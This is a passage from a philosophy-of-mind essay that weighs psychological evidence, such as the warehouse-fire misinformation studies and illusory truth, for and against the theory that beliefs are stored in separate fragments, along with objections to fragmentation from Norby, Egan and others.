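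The model also implies a way to prevent a response from returning. If an abrupt change leads an animal to infer that it is in a new situation, a gradual change should lead it to revise what it already learned. In a 2013 experiment with rats, Gershman and colleagues made electric shocks gradually rarer instead of stopping them all at once, and the rats' fear was less likely to come back. A theory in which new places open new fragments doesn't predict this, since the rats were in the same place either way.

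A defender of separate stores could reply that latent causes are fragments. The model does keep a separate record for each situation and mostly revises one at a time. But the animal uses all the records on every trial, weighting each according to how probable its situation is. The division also comes from the animal's evidence about the world, and may be the best way to learn when the same bell means different things in different places.

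Bendaña and Mandelbaum similarly argue that implicit bias returns after training because other fragments still hold unchanged copies of the association. This adds little to the evidence from conditioning, since a change of cues could also make the bias return if there were only one store.

### The warehouse fire

Experiments on retractions offer better evidence, because the original claim and its correction can't both be true. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave each of 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire, one to a page, and told them not to turn back. In two of the three groups, the fifth message said that a closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. A correction saying that the closet had been empty came on the next page for one group and in the twelfth message for the other. The control group read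 in the fifth message that the closet was empty.

The students wrote down what they remembered, then spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. They then answered ten questions about the facts, ten that required inferences (such as why the fire was so intense), and two about whether the messages contained any corrections.

| Average per student | Correction on the next page | Correction near the end | Never told about the cylinders |
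|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences that fit careless storage of paint and gas | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Mentions of paint or gas cylinders as if they were there | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Students who recalled the correction | 91% | 100% | – |

Forgetting the correction doesn't explain this, since the results were the same when Johnson and Seifert left out the few students who didn't recall it. Conclusions that students drew before the correction and failed to remove don't explain it well either, because the group that read the correction on the next page had little time to draw any but relied on the false information just as much. Johnson and Seifert concluded that people also retrieve discredited information after the correction. Readers may use it to make sense of later details, such as explosions and toxic fumes, or they may simply think of cylinders easily because they have read about them.

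Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, reported further experiments and named the effect. Bendaña and Mandelbaum note that 90% of the students who saw the correction still referred to the paint or gas, with answers such as "Burning paint", but that some of their other answers relied on the correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the students believed both the false report and the correction, and that the type of question determined which belief they used.

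I doubt the students believed the false report. They were answering questions about a story, and could treat the story as true without believing there had been a fire. One question was only about the "possible cause" of the fumes. Students in the control group, who had never heard of the paint and cylinders, still mentioned them once on average. We therefore can't learn much from the 90% figure until we compare it with what people would have guessed anyway, though the difference between the groups is real.

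The result also fits Bendaña and Mandelbaum's own theory less well than it first appears. They hold that a new environment opens a new fragment, and that a contradiction within a fragment automatically starts a revision. The students read both messages in the same room, from the same booklet, and in one group on consecutive pages, so by this theory they should have put both into one fragment and removed the contradiction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the false report went into a fragment about the causes of the fire and the correction into another, perhaps because the correction offered no other cause or just because it came later. They also hold that a correction tends to go into a new fragment when people are busy or distracted. But if turning a page can open a new fragment, the theory is not much help in predicting when people will notice a contradiction.

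Cues explain the result more simply than separate stores do. A question about toxic fumes resembles a message about paint much more than a message about an empty closet, so it is more likely to remind students of the paint. An empty closet also doesn't explain the fumes, so a student who remembers that the closet was empty still needs an explanation to write down.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum report a similar pattern in a 1992 experiment by Anderson and Kellam. People first thought of reasons why firefighting might be connected with avoiding risk, came to believe in the connection, and then saw data that contradicted it. They relied on their original idea when answering questions about concrete cases, and on the data when answering general ones. They may have had two stores, but a question about a particular firefighter also reminds people more of the firefighters they had just imagined than a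 general question does.

### How well the effect of retractions holds up

Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated the 1994 experiment online with 44 French speakers. Participants answered six questions by dividing ten points among four possible explanations, one of which involved the false information. Those who had read the false information gave that explanation an average of 21.7 points out of 60, compared with 15.8 for the control group. An even split would have given it 15, so the control group hardly favoured it.

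The difference between the groups was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 found in the original experiment. With so few participants, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.08 to 1.29.

Connor Desai and Reimers (2019), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, changed what the control group read. According to Laurent and colleagues, the control group in two of the experiments never read the original claim about the paint and cylinders, but did read a correction saying that the closet "reportedly" containing them had been empty. This group referred to the paint and cylinders as often as the group that had read the original claim. Connor Desai and Reimers thought mentioning the materials was enough to influence people, while Laurent and colleagues think the correction may have worked. Either way, a false belief in another store can't easily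 explain the control group's answers, because nobody had told them the materials were there.

How often people use information they know to be false also depends heavily on the story. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, between 50% and 81% of the people in each group who read a correction about the warehouse fire used the false information at least once while acknowledging that it was wrong. For a story about a van crash, the figure was 18% to 25%, and most people remembered the correction and didn't use the false information at all. *Did he or didn't he* tested retractions of claims about a man called John, for example that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. A retracted claim continued to influence people's impressions of him in one experiment, but not in two others.

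Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections don't entirely remove the effect of false information. The average remaining effect was a correlation of only −0.05, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The studies differed in what they measured and how, so the effect in the warehouse task may be larger. But a theory of why contradictory information routinely survives also has to explain why corrections so often work.

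One of Walter and Tukachinsky's results fits the idea of separate stores. Corrections worked less well when some time had passed since the false information, and the delay would have given people more opportunity to open a new fragment. But it would also have changed the context, and Walter and Tukachinsky see their results as consistent with theories of mental models, in which readers build a single account of what happened and may fail to revise it completely. Removing the cylinders from that account would leave the explosions unexplained, so people tend to keep them.

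Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested this idea against the view that people just fail to retrieve the correction. They gave 435 people a fictitious news report in which the original claim and the retraction each came from either a journalist or a blogger. Some participants learned the source just before each statement, and others just after. Everyone answered questions about their understanding of the event twice, once after the original claim and once after the retraction.

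Learning about the source late made no difference to people's final judgements. It would have made a difference if people weighed up the two statements when they retrieved them, because they knew the source by the time they judged. Among people who knew the source beforehand, each statement had more influence when its source was more credible. Their understanding of the event after the retraction accounted for all of the effect of the original source's credibility and part of the effect of the retractor's.

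This counts against the simplest version of my cue model, in which everything depends on retrieval. The evidence that people's understanding caused their final judgements is weaker, since both measures recorded agreement with much the same information. The results don't favour separate stores either, because a single, partly revised account of the event would also produce them.

The effect is also hard to prevent. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that people relied less on outdated information after a detailed warning about the effect, but still relied on it to some extent. If the problem were only that they didn't think to look for the correction, we might expect such a warning to help more.

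### Repeated falsehoods

People are more likely to judge a statement true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar sentences are easier to read, and this ease, called fluency, makes them seem true. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, tested the assumption that this happens only when people don't know the answer. Some participants who could correctly name the short pleated skirt worn by Scots were still more inclined to believe that it is called a sari after reading that it was. According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, participants who had to choose between true and false judged about half of the known falsehoods true after seeing them once before.

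Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how people make these judgements. In the knowledge-first model, fluency matters only when someone fails to retrieve the relevant knowledge. In the fluency-first model, people consult their knowledge only when fluency hasn't already decided the matter. Let *K* be the chance of retrieving the knowledge, *F* the chance that fluency leads to the answer "true", and *G* the chance of guessing "true". For a false statement, the chance of answering "true" is:

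- Knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*]
- Fluency first: *F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*

Suppose someone knows the answer well (*K* = 0.9), *G* is 0.5, and repetition raises *F* from 0.2 to 0.3. If knowledge comes first, the chance of answering "true" rises from 6% to 6.5%. If fluency comes first, it rises from 24% to 33.5%. Well-known facts are therefore a good test of the two models. Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better.

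*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges this conclusion. It points out that a false sentence may be a poor cue for the fact that contradicts it, so people may retrieve their knowledge less often when they read a false sentence than a true one. Once the knowledge-first model allowed for this difference, seven existing data sets no longer clearly favoured either model.

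A new experiment with 198 people then included falsehoods that were obviously implausible. Repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, in plausible falsehoods by 0.25 and in implausible ones by 0.17. Only the knowledge-first model fitted this pattern. In a second experiment, 126 students read a hint before each statement, such as "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not" before a statement about which aircraft has no engine. Helpful hints made students much better at telling true from false, but didn't reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, though not well.

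So repetition still affects people who know better, but only slightly when they know the answer very well. Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat the effect as evidence of contradictory beliefs. I think it is weak evidence, because people who call the sari sentence true may only be going by how familiar it feels. That requires some memory of having read the sentence, but they needn't have stored it as a belief. Like Jack with his neighbour's name, they retrieve a fact in response to one question and not another.

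Experiments on choice blindness also raise this problem. People chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenters then showed them the other face as if it were the one they had chosen. Most didn't notice and justified a choice they hadn't made. In a Swedish study, people sometimes defended a moral statement after the experimenters had changed "permissible" to "forbidden" in it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say these people hold both attitudes and use one or the other depending on the situation. But people can make up a justification on the spot, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum's explanation would require them to have already held contradictory opinions about a great many faces.

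### Two guesses from one person

Averaging guesses from many people often gives a better answer than asking one person, because their errors partly cancel out. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found that this also works with two guesses from the same person. They asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the gain was larger after three weeks. A preregistered replication by Sara Steegen and colleagues in 2014 also found that averaging improved accuracy.

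Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that if a person's first guess used all their information, a second guess could only add noise. They think the two guesses have partly independent errors because they draw on different fragments. The second guesses were less accurate on average, so people hadn't simply found better information.

This argument works only if the first guess has no random error. Suppose each guess is off by a shared bias *b* plus a random error with variance *s*², and the two random errors have correlation *r*. The expected squared error is *b*² + *s*² for one guess and *b*² + *s*²(1 + *r*)/2 for the average of two, so the average is better whenever *r* is less than 1.

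For example, if *b* and *s* are both 10 percentage points, the expected squared error is 200 for one guess. For the average of two guesses, it is 190 if *r* is 0.8, as it might be when they are made a minute apart, and 160 if *r* is 0.2, as it might be when they are made three weeks apart. A person could get these results by recalling a different handful of examples each time from a single store. The experiment shows that people don't use everything they know when they guess, which is a problem for the web model, but it doesn't show whether they keep the rest in a separate store.

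### Mixed-up lists, doorways and fire experts

Almut Hupbach and colleagues (2008) asked people to memorise 20 everyday objects, such as a tennis ball and a stapler, presented in a distinctive container such as a blue basket. Later the participants learned a second set of objects on a table. One group did this after returning to the original room and describing the earlier session. The other group did it in a different room with a different experimenter.

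When the experimenters later asked people to recall the first set, those who had received the reminder often included objects from the second, but they didn't include objects from the first set when recalling the second. The other group mixed up the sets far less often, and about equally in both directions. According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, later versions with recognition tests gave similar results.

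They explain that the reminder reopened the fragment for the first set, so people added the new objects to it. This accounts for the mistakes about the first set. But if both sets ended up in the same fragment, people should also have made mistakes about the second set, unless something else in memory indicated which day each object came from.

In 2011, Sederberg, Gershman and colleagues used a retrieved-context model to explain why the mistakes went only one way. In this model, the reminder brings back the context of the first session, so people link the new objects to both the old context and the current one. When they are then asked for the first set, they use the old context, which is linked to all the objects. For the second set they use the later context, which has much weaker links to the first objects. This seems to me the clearest case in which a single-store model explains a detail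 that the fragment model leaves open.

The evidence about doorways is weaker. Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite a 2006 finding by Gabriel Radvansky and David Copeland that people more easily forget what they are carrying when they walk into another room, even when the distance and time are the same. But when Jessica McFadyen and colleagues tested this in four experiments in 2021, walking through doorways mostly had no effect on memory. Even if the effect is real in some conditions, changing rooms also changes the context, which could explain the forgetting without separate stores.

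Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner's *Knowledge Partitioning* (2000) provides a better example of divided knowledge. The researchers asked experienced fire commanders to predict how simulated bushfires would spread. When the wind and the slope pushed a fire in opposite directions, the commanders' predictions depended on whether they were told it was a wildfire or a back burn, which firefighters light to remove fuel from the path of a larger fire. The physical conditions were the same in both cases, so the predictions contradicted each other.

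The commanders had years of relevant experience and were making the kind of judgement they made at work, so we can't easily say that they were just playing along with a story. But the words "back burn" would remind a commander of earlier back burns, which crews may have lit in conditions where these fires behaved differently from wildfires. Michael Kalish, Lewandowsky and John Kruschke later explained similar results in laboratory tasks by supposing that people learn several simple rules and that context helps to select one. Their model divides knowledge into separate rules, but leaves open whether those rules are in different stores.

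### Two stores, or one store that is only half accessible

In a footnote, Bendaña and Mandelbaum come close to accepting that these experiments can't decide the matter. They hold that something counts as a database at least partly because of which information it lets a process reach, so they see no important difference between two stores and one that is only half accessible. They also ask what evidence could show whether a failure of recall comes from poor organisation or a poor search, and say they have no idea how to answer this.

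This is a large concession, because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had criticised philosophers such as Elga and Rayo for describing inconsistent behaviour without explaining it. They offered what they saw as a deeper explanation, that contradictory beliefs persist because people store them apart. But if storing beliefs apart means that people can reach only some of them at a time, the explanation is just that access is selective, which theorists who posit a single store also accept.

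The rest of the architectural claim is about how the mind revises beliefs rather than how it accesses them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum still say that the mind may have several copies of a belief, that it normally revises one fragment at a time, and that it automatically detects contradictions within a fragment. These claims could be false even if recall depends heavily on the situation. Several kinds of evidence are relevant to them, but none is decisive.

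The most obvious test is whether updates transfer between settings. Suppose Nora has learned both at the café and in the park that warblers come through in May, and then someone in the park convinces her that they come in April. If she has one belief that she can reach from both places, she should now say April at the café too. If she has two copies, she may still say May there. But she may also say May if she has one store and adds new information without deleting the old, because being in the café will remind her of what she heard there. Renewal in conditioning is ambiguous in the same way. A better experiment would vary how closely the place of the test resembled the place of the correction. Her answers should change gradually with the resemblance if she has a single store, and more suddenly if she has separate ones.

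Interference could also help distinguish the cue model from separate fragments. In the cue model, memories that match the same cue compete. If the gas cylinders account for 6 of the 10 points of total match strength, learning other things that match the question with a combined strength of 5 lowers the cylinders' share from 60% to 40%, wherever the person learned them. If a search reaches only one fragment, new material in another fragment should make no difference. In Hupbach's experiment, learning the lists in different rooms greatly reduced the confusion between them but didn't eliminate it. This fits partial separation slightly better than strict division, though a few mistakes could also come from people searching the wrong fragment.

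Response times might reveal whether someone has more than one copy of a belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect people to judge a stored belief, such as that there are eight planets, faster than something they have to infer from it, such as that there are fewer than 127. Similarly, Nora should answer quickly in the park if she has a copy of the fact about warblers for use there, and more slowly if she has to think of the café first. But she would also be slower if the park were a poorer cue to a single memory, so response times would be most useful alongside a test of whether corrections transfer.

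The traditional evidence for separate systems is that one brain injury impairs one ability and spares another, while a different injury does the reverse. The two abilities then probably depend on partly different mechanisms. There is evidence of this kind for knowledge about living things and knowledge about tools. But those categories divide knowledge by subject, whereas Bendaña and Mandelbaum's fragments mostly follow places and occasions, and Nora's café and park both contain birds and furniture. It would be strong evidence for their theory if an injury removed everything she had learned at Bar Bert, whatever the cue, and spared what she had learned about the same subjects in the park. The absence of such cases wouldn't refute the theory, because a fragment needn't have its own place in the brain.

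## The objection that fragments only restate the behaviour

A philosopher who finds the evidence for separate stores inconclusive can drop the claim about storage and still use fragments to describe which beliefs a person acts on, and when. Aaron Norby argues that such descriptions explain nothing, because putting someone's beliefs in different fragments only restates figuratively that the person acts on one belief in some situations and on a conflicting one in others.

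His example is a man called Magellan, who believes that Apple Street runs north–south, that Banana Street runs east–west, and that the two streets are parallel. Some of the directions he gives would be right if the first two beliefs were true, and others would be right if the third were true, but he has never had all three in mind at once. The case adapts Lewis's Princeton example, in which both fragments include the belief that the lines are parallel. Here that belief has its own fragment.

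The standard view of action, which Norby calls the classical view, gives no prediction about Magellan, because his three beliefs can't all be true. A fragmentation theorist adds that only some of his beliefs guide him at any one time. The objection is that this addition corresponds to nothing we know about memory and doesn't help us predict his actions.

### Cues cut across the known divisions of memory

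Suppose first that fragments are real divisions of memory, of a sort that psychologists might already have found. Norby argues against this roughly as follows:

1. Two beliefs are in different fragments if a person can use one of them in situations where they fail to use the other.
2. Whether someone uses a belief depends on the cues around them, on how recently they last recalled it and on how often they have rehearsed it.
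3. These factors can differ between two beliefs in the same memory system.
4. So two beliefs in the same memory system can be in different fragments, and the boundaries between fragments don't follow the boundaries between systems.

He illustrates this with the evidence that people have separate systems for knowledge about living things and about tools. Imagine a woman who believes that octopuses have eight legs, that octopuses aren't arachnids (the group that includes spiders), and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus may bring to mind her beliefs about octopuses but not her beliefs about spiders, so she never notices the conflict. All three beliefs are about animals and may well be in one system, but a fragmentation theorist would still have to separate them.

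Norby doesn't think networks of associated ideas would do any better. The links in such networks can be temporary, hold only in certain contexts or run in one direction. Two beliefs can also be close in one respect and distant in another, for example when one cue brings both to mind and another brings only one.

Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, gives a slightly different version of the objection. Psychologists describe divisions between beliefs about different subjects, but someone with two mental maps has conflicting beliefs about the same road. Johnston isn't sure the objection is fatal, because a fragmentation theorist could use research on memory to fill in the missing detail, as Cherniak suggested.

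The argument shows that fragments aren't the large memory systems in psychology textbooks. It doesn't rule out smaller groupings inside those systems, such as Cherniak's compartments, which he defined as sets of beliefs that tend to come to mind together. But the smaller and more changeable the groupings are, the harder it is to say what they add to a description of the cues.

### What it means for a fragment to be active

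Norby then allows that fragments might be a useful way to model people even if nothing in the mind corresponds to them. On this reading, two beliefs are in different fragments simply because the person uses them in different circumstances. The theory would still need some general connection between belief and action. Norby proposes, on the theory's behalf, that if you believe that *p*, you are disposed to act as if *p* is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active.

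This law is uninformative because nobody could fail to satisfy it, given what "active" means. According to Norby, a fragment is active when the beliefs in it are guiding what the person does, and for beliefs to guide someone is partly for that person to be disposed to act as if they are true. If we substitute this definition, the law is that whenever you are disposed to act as if the beliefs in the fragment are true, and *p* is one of them, you are disposed to act as if *p* is true.

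Psychologists also talk about activation, but they don't face this problem. Some of them look for the conditions in which a piece of knowledge becomes active, and their findings could have turned out differently. Others use the word for a particular process in the mind or brain. If the law used "activation" in that sense, it would no longer be trivial, but it would be false, because people sometimes have activated knowledge that doesn't affect what they do.

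A fragmentation theorist could add the psychologists' conditions to the law. We might find, for example, that Magellan treats the streets as parallel when he gives directions from one to the other, and relies on his compass beliefs when someone asks which way is north. Norby replies that we could then predict his behaviour from these conditions alone and stop talking about fragments.

That last step is unjustified, because a fragment normally contains more than one belief. Magellan's two beliefs about compass directions are in the same fragment. So if he is disposed to act as if Apple Street runs north–south, he should also be disposed, in the same circumstances, to act as if Banana Street runs east–west. This prediction follows from Norby's definition of "active", and it could easily be false. Magellan might rely on the first belief whenever he talks to tourists but never on the second,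 in which case the theorist has grouped Magellan's beliefs wrongly.

The law is therefore trivial for a single belief but not for a group, which makes the argument from cues more important. If each belief has its own cues, which only partly overlap with those of related beliefs, few groups of beliefs will become available together, and claims about fragments will often be false. A false claim isn't empty, so a critic can't make both objections to the same fragment.

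Schwarz, in his 2004 post, also denied that fragmentation is trivial. On his account, a person is fragmented about P only if all of these hold:

- In some contexts, the best explanation of what they do assumes that they take P to be true.
- In other contexts, the best explanation assumes that they don't.
- A change of belief can't explain the difference.

A man who gives contradictory directions because he looked at a map between the two answers doesn't meet the last condition. So we can be wrong to call someone fragmented. But even if we learned that Magellan meets all three conditions, we wouldn't know from that alone which way he will send the next tourist.

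### Acting as if something is true without believing it

A more cautious theorist could give up on saying when a fragment is active and claim only that someone who believes that *p* will act as if *p* in some circumstances. Norby objects that this is also true of people who don't believe that *p*.

He uses Robert Stalnaker's notion of acceptance, which covers belief and also other ways of treating something as true. Mere acceptance is accepting a claim for a limited purpose without believing it, or even while believing it is false. In an example close to one of Stalnaker's, you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know that his tooth isn't gold, but the tooth doesn't matter, so I don't correct you. In this conversation I act as if he has a gold tooth, although I don't believe he does.

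The same is true of someone who assumes a claim for the sake of argument, or who gets absorbed in a game of pretence. Norby concedes that we might distinguish these states from belief in other ways, such as by how they arise. But they also seem to differ obviously from belief in what they lead people to do, and he thinks a theory of belief should describe that difference. The classical view can describe it, because it implies that believers act as if *p* across a wide range of circumstances, but it doesn't account for Magellan's case.

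Elga and Rayo can answer part of this, since on their account a belief has to show up in enough of the typical dispositions, not just on one row of the access table. I have hardly any of the dispositions typical of believing that the thief has a gold tooth. I wouldn't mention gold to the police, and I wouldn't be surprised to see an ordinary white tooth when they caught him. Magellan has many of the dispositions typical of each of his beliefs, so a standard could easily include him and exclude me.

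Counting dispositions works less well for a long pretence. A spy who has posed as a Canadian for twenty years acts almost everywhere as if he were Canadian, perhaps more consistently than Magellan acts on any of his beliefs about the streets. The spy's reason for acting this way shows that he doesn't believe he is Canadian.

The decision rule for access tables takes such reasons into account, because it combines a person's information with what they want. In the conversation about the hat, I want to keep things moving. Asking which way the man with the gold tooth ran does that well, even if my credence in the gold tooth is only 0.02, so the row of my table for this conversation doesn't need to include a gold tooth.

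A bet would bring out the difference. Suppose the stakes are 10 units either way:

- My expected gain from betting on the gold tooth is 0.02 × 10 − 0.98 × 10 = −9.6, so I decline.
- If Magellan's credence that the streets are parallel is 0.9 while he gives directions, his expected gain from betting on it is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so he accepts.

The spy should decline too, provided nobody is watching. But an access table can have a separate row for the offer of a bet, because the offer is a new choice. A theorist who can add rows freely could say that I had the information about a gold tooth while we were talking and lost it when you offered the bet. So the reply to Norby works only if something limits how finely we may divide the conditions.

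### How finely to divide the conditions

Egan thinks that anyone who models belief with fragments needs a principled limit on how narrow the role of each belief state can be. If we can assign a different belief state to every small piece of behaviour, we can "explain" whatever a person does, and the model becomes an elaborate list of their dispositions. He also thinks there should be some possible pattern of behaviour that we couldn't properly attribute to beliefs and desires. He says that how to meet these requirements is an urgent open question.

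Elga and Rayo propose that the conditions be fine enough for the table to account for as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough for it to describe those dispositions in a reasonably systematic way. Their proposal reflects the view that a theory can explain facts by identifying a pattern and showing that the facts are instances of it.

One of their own cases shows how this works. When Andy goes to Leicester Square on foot, he treats Charing Cross Road as if it runs east–west, but when he goes by train, he treats it as if it runs north–south. Suppose we have observed ten of his responses:

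| Situation | After arriving on foot | After arriving by train |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks him which way is north | Points across the road | Points along the road |
| He draws a map with north at the top | Draws the road from left to right | Draws the road from top to bottom |
| He wants to watch the sunset | Looks along the road | Looks across the road |
| He hears that a café is due south | Leaves the road | Follows the road |
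| A driver wants to go east | Tells her to stay on the road | Tells her to turn off the road |

We could make an access table with ten rows, one for each response. We could also make one with two rows:

- If Andy has arrived on foot, he has the information that the road runs east–west.
- If Andy has arrived by train, he has the information that the road runs north–south.

Both tables fit everything we have seen. Suppose Andy arrives by train and wants to eat outside that evening. A cold north wind is forecast, which would blow straight down a north–south road. He can book dinner on Charing Cross Road or in a side street. The two-row table predicts that he will choose the side street. The ten-row table has no row for booking dinner, so it gives no prediction. We might notice that all five of its rows for arriving by train fit a north–south road and expect his next choice to fit one too, but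 then we would be using the two-row table.

The shorter table explains more because it can fit fewer patterns of responses. Each response fits one direction of the road or the other, so ten responses could form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. A table with ten rows can fit any of them, but a table with one row for walking and one for the train can fit only four, because each row has two possible entries. If Andy had responded at random, the two-row table would have had a 4 in 1,024, or 1 in 256, chance of fitting.

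The table's rows have to be few, and they also have to depend on something we can identify before Andy responds, such as how he arrived. Suppose the two rows were instead for "situations in which Andy's east–west map is active" and "situations in which his north–south map is active", and we could tell which map was active only by watching what he did. Those rows would fit all 1,024 patterns and predict nothing about the restaurant. Norby objects to the word "active" for this reason, and the objection is right about such a table.

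Searching for a suitable feature afterwards also makes a good fit less impressive, though not worthless. If we tried 20 features that each divided the ten situations differently, we could fit at most 42 of the 1,024 patterns, or about 4%. (Each feature adds two patterns, and all of them share the two in which Andy always treats the road the same way.)

The two-row table also meets Egan's demand that some behaviour count against it. If Andy had pointed in a new direction every minute, no short table would have fitted him, and we would have had to say he was guessing or confused. Elga and Rayo accept such limits. They say access tables may not suit some of the reactions Gendler calls aliefs, because those reactions aren't robust or aren't naturally explained as rational.

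Their rule gives no way to weigh system against accuracy. Suppose Andy arrives by train one day and points across the road to show where north is. We could add a third row, or treat the response as a slip. We could also reasonably wait to see whether he does it again in circumstances we can describe, such as only when it is dark. But that is a judgement about when a pattern is worth recording, and the two requirements don't settle it.

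### What the pattern leaves out

The two-row table explains why Andy's ten responses aren't a coincidence, but not why the way he arrives makes a difference. We need to know that as soon as he does something new, such as coming by bus, because then neither row applies.

In Johnston's version of the case, a misleading turn in the railway line causes Andy's error on the train. If so, whether he gets the direction right from the bus should depend on the turns it takes, and a train on a straighter line should leave him with the same map as walking does. He may instead have learned his way around from the station years ago, and the station may still remind him of what he learned. In that case, a straighter line should make no difference as long as it ends at the same station. Both explanations are consistent with the table.

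In some cases we do know the cause. Elga and Rayo mention a "split-brain" patient, whose brain halves were separated when surgeons cut the main connection between them. Experimenters show him a chicken on his left and a shovel on his right at the same time. He says he sees a shovel, but when they ask him to hand over a toy like the thing he sees, he gives them a toy chicken. We could describe him with the same kind of table as Andy's, with one row for speaking and one for choosing an object, but Andy has had no such surgery. The patient's division also affects what he has just seen, so it doesn't show that healthy people divide their long-term memories similarly.

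A table that describes a person at one time also leaves out how they learn. Egan suggests that a model should specify what each belief state contains, what behaviour it guides and which evidence it responds to. New evidence can't normally reach every state, because the states would then become more alike as the person learned, and it would be hard to see how anyone became fragmented.

This addition would give us more ways to test the model. Suppose Andy walks to Leicester Square, looks at a compass and finds that the road runs north–south. If his five responses on foot depend on one body of information, correcting it should change all five, even though the compass directly answers only the question about north. If only that answer changes, the responses have less in common than the two-row table implies.

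### Separate stores as the explanation

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make the same complaint about fragments without stores, and offer separate stores as the remedy. They distinguish failing to store something from failing to reach it. A stored belief can be more or less accessible in several respects, such as how many mental processes can use it, how easily, and in how many conditions. A person who gradually forgets a name may lose these forms of access one at a time, and psychologists could test for each separately.

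Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory avoids the charge of triviality because its principles specify which fragment will be active without mentioning the behaviour to be explained. For example, the principles imply that when Nora recalls one thing she learned in a café, this should help her recall other things she learned there. This prediction doesn't follow merely from the fact that people act inconsistently, and it could turn out to be false.

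But a single store with the right cues would have the same effect, which partly supports Norby's suspicion that the predictions come from the conditions rather than the fragments.

Egan also questions whether Bendaña and Mandelbaum's fragments can account for Ron, who plays excellent chess while giving terrible advice. If the surroundings determine which fragment is active, Ron should use the same one for both, since he does them at the same time and in the same room. If both fragments are active, the principle of Merge implies that they should combine and that Ron's advice should improve. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could reply that his skill at chess isn't stored as beliefs, or that he switches very quickly between fragments. Either reply would save the theory but would make it harder to test.

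Johnston makes a similar point about deliberate reasoning. Someone who resolves for the fourth time to give up smoking has good past evidence that they will fail. They also have to plan on the basis that they will succeed, since otherwise there is little point in resolving. Johnston argues that such a person does best to reason with both beliefs, and that people do reason this way. If that is right, it is a mistake to assume that a person uses only one fragment in each piece of reasoning, however well we can predict which one.

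Johnston still thinks it helps to divide beliefs into groups, and proposes doing so by modes of reasoning. These are sets of rules and habits that people develop for common kinds of problem, such as finding their way or deciding whom to trust. We can identify a mode of reasoning without first finding a contradiction, so the groups don't merely restate the inconsistent behaviour. But Johnston counts finding one's way on foot and by train as the same mode, so the proposal doesn't explain Andy's inconsistency, which Johnston regards as a plain mistake.

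### Explaining too little or claiming too much

In *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, Michael Murez describes a dilemma for both fragments and mental files, which risk being either "explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". The replies to Norby show how a theorist could end up with either problem.

Fragments explain little if all they require is that people can't always use everything they know. Bendaña and Mandelbaum come close to this when they discuss a 2011 memory model by Ecker and colleagues, in which recall involves random sampling from memory. They count it as an instance of fragmentation because it allows for duplicates, contradictions and updates that don't reach everything. Evidence for such a model is little help in deciding whether memories made in a café have their own store. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* similarly objects that theorists who treat beliefs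 as dispositions only restate the conflict between what a biased person says and does when they describe that person as fragmented.

Specifying fragments precisely creates the other danger. For example, Bendaña and Mandelbaum's rules about new places and contradictions fit badly with the warehouse experiments, and loosening the rules to fit removes much of their content.

The claim that Andy has one map for walking and another for the train falls between these two. It isn't about stores, so no finding about memory systems would refute it. But it goes beyond the ten responses, because it implies that he will act on the same map in new situations. With Egan's addition, it also implies that correcting one map will change everything that depends on it. Andy's behaviour could contradict either implication. If he looked at the compass and changed his answer about north but went on drawing the road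 from left to right, we would need to add another row. After a few more results like that, we would again have only a list of what he does.

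## Can descriptions of the whole person stand without internal structure?

When we say that Andy has one map for walking and another for the train, we are describing Andy, not his brain. The description helps us predict what he will do next, but it leaves open what happens in his head to make him do it. Dispositionalists think such a description can be the whole truth about what he believes. Representationalists think his beliefs are the internal states that cause his behaviour, and that the description covers only their effects.

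### Belief on the surface

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) compared believing something to having a personality trait. To be hot-tempered is just to be prone to anger at small provocations, slow to cool off after a fight, and so on. To believe there is beer in the fridge is to fit the stereotype of someone who believes it. Such a person goes to the fridge when they want a beer, feels surprised if they find none, and readily concludes that there is beer in the house. We should expect such responses only if nothing interferes, so a host who keeps quiet about the beer because his guests have had enough still believes it is there.

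Schwitzgebel's latest defence of the view is *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He calls the view superficialism because it makes what someone believes depend only on facts near the surface. These include what a person does, what they consciously feel and what they are ready to infer, but not brain states or the low-level workings of the mind.

Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan acts, feels and reasons about them exactly as Trina does, but has a very different internal architecture. We could keep the word "belief" for Trina and say that Jordan "schmelieves" they are hideous. But we would then want a third word for what Trina and Jordan share, and we would use it for anyone whose architecture we hadn't examined, which is nearly everyone. Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" already has the third word's meaning, or should have it.

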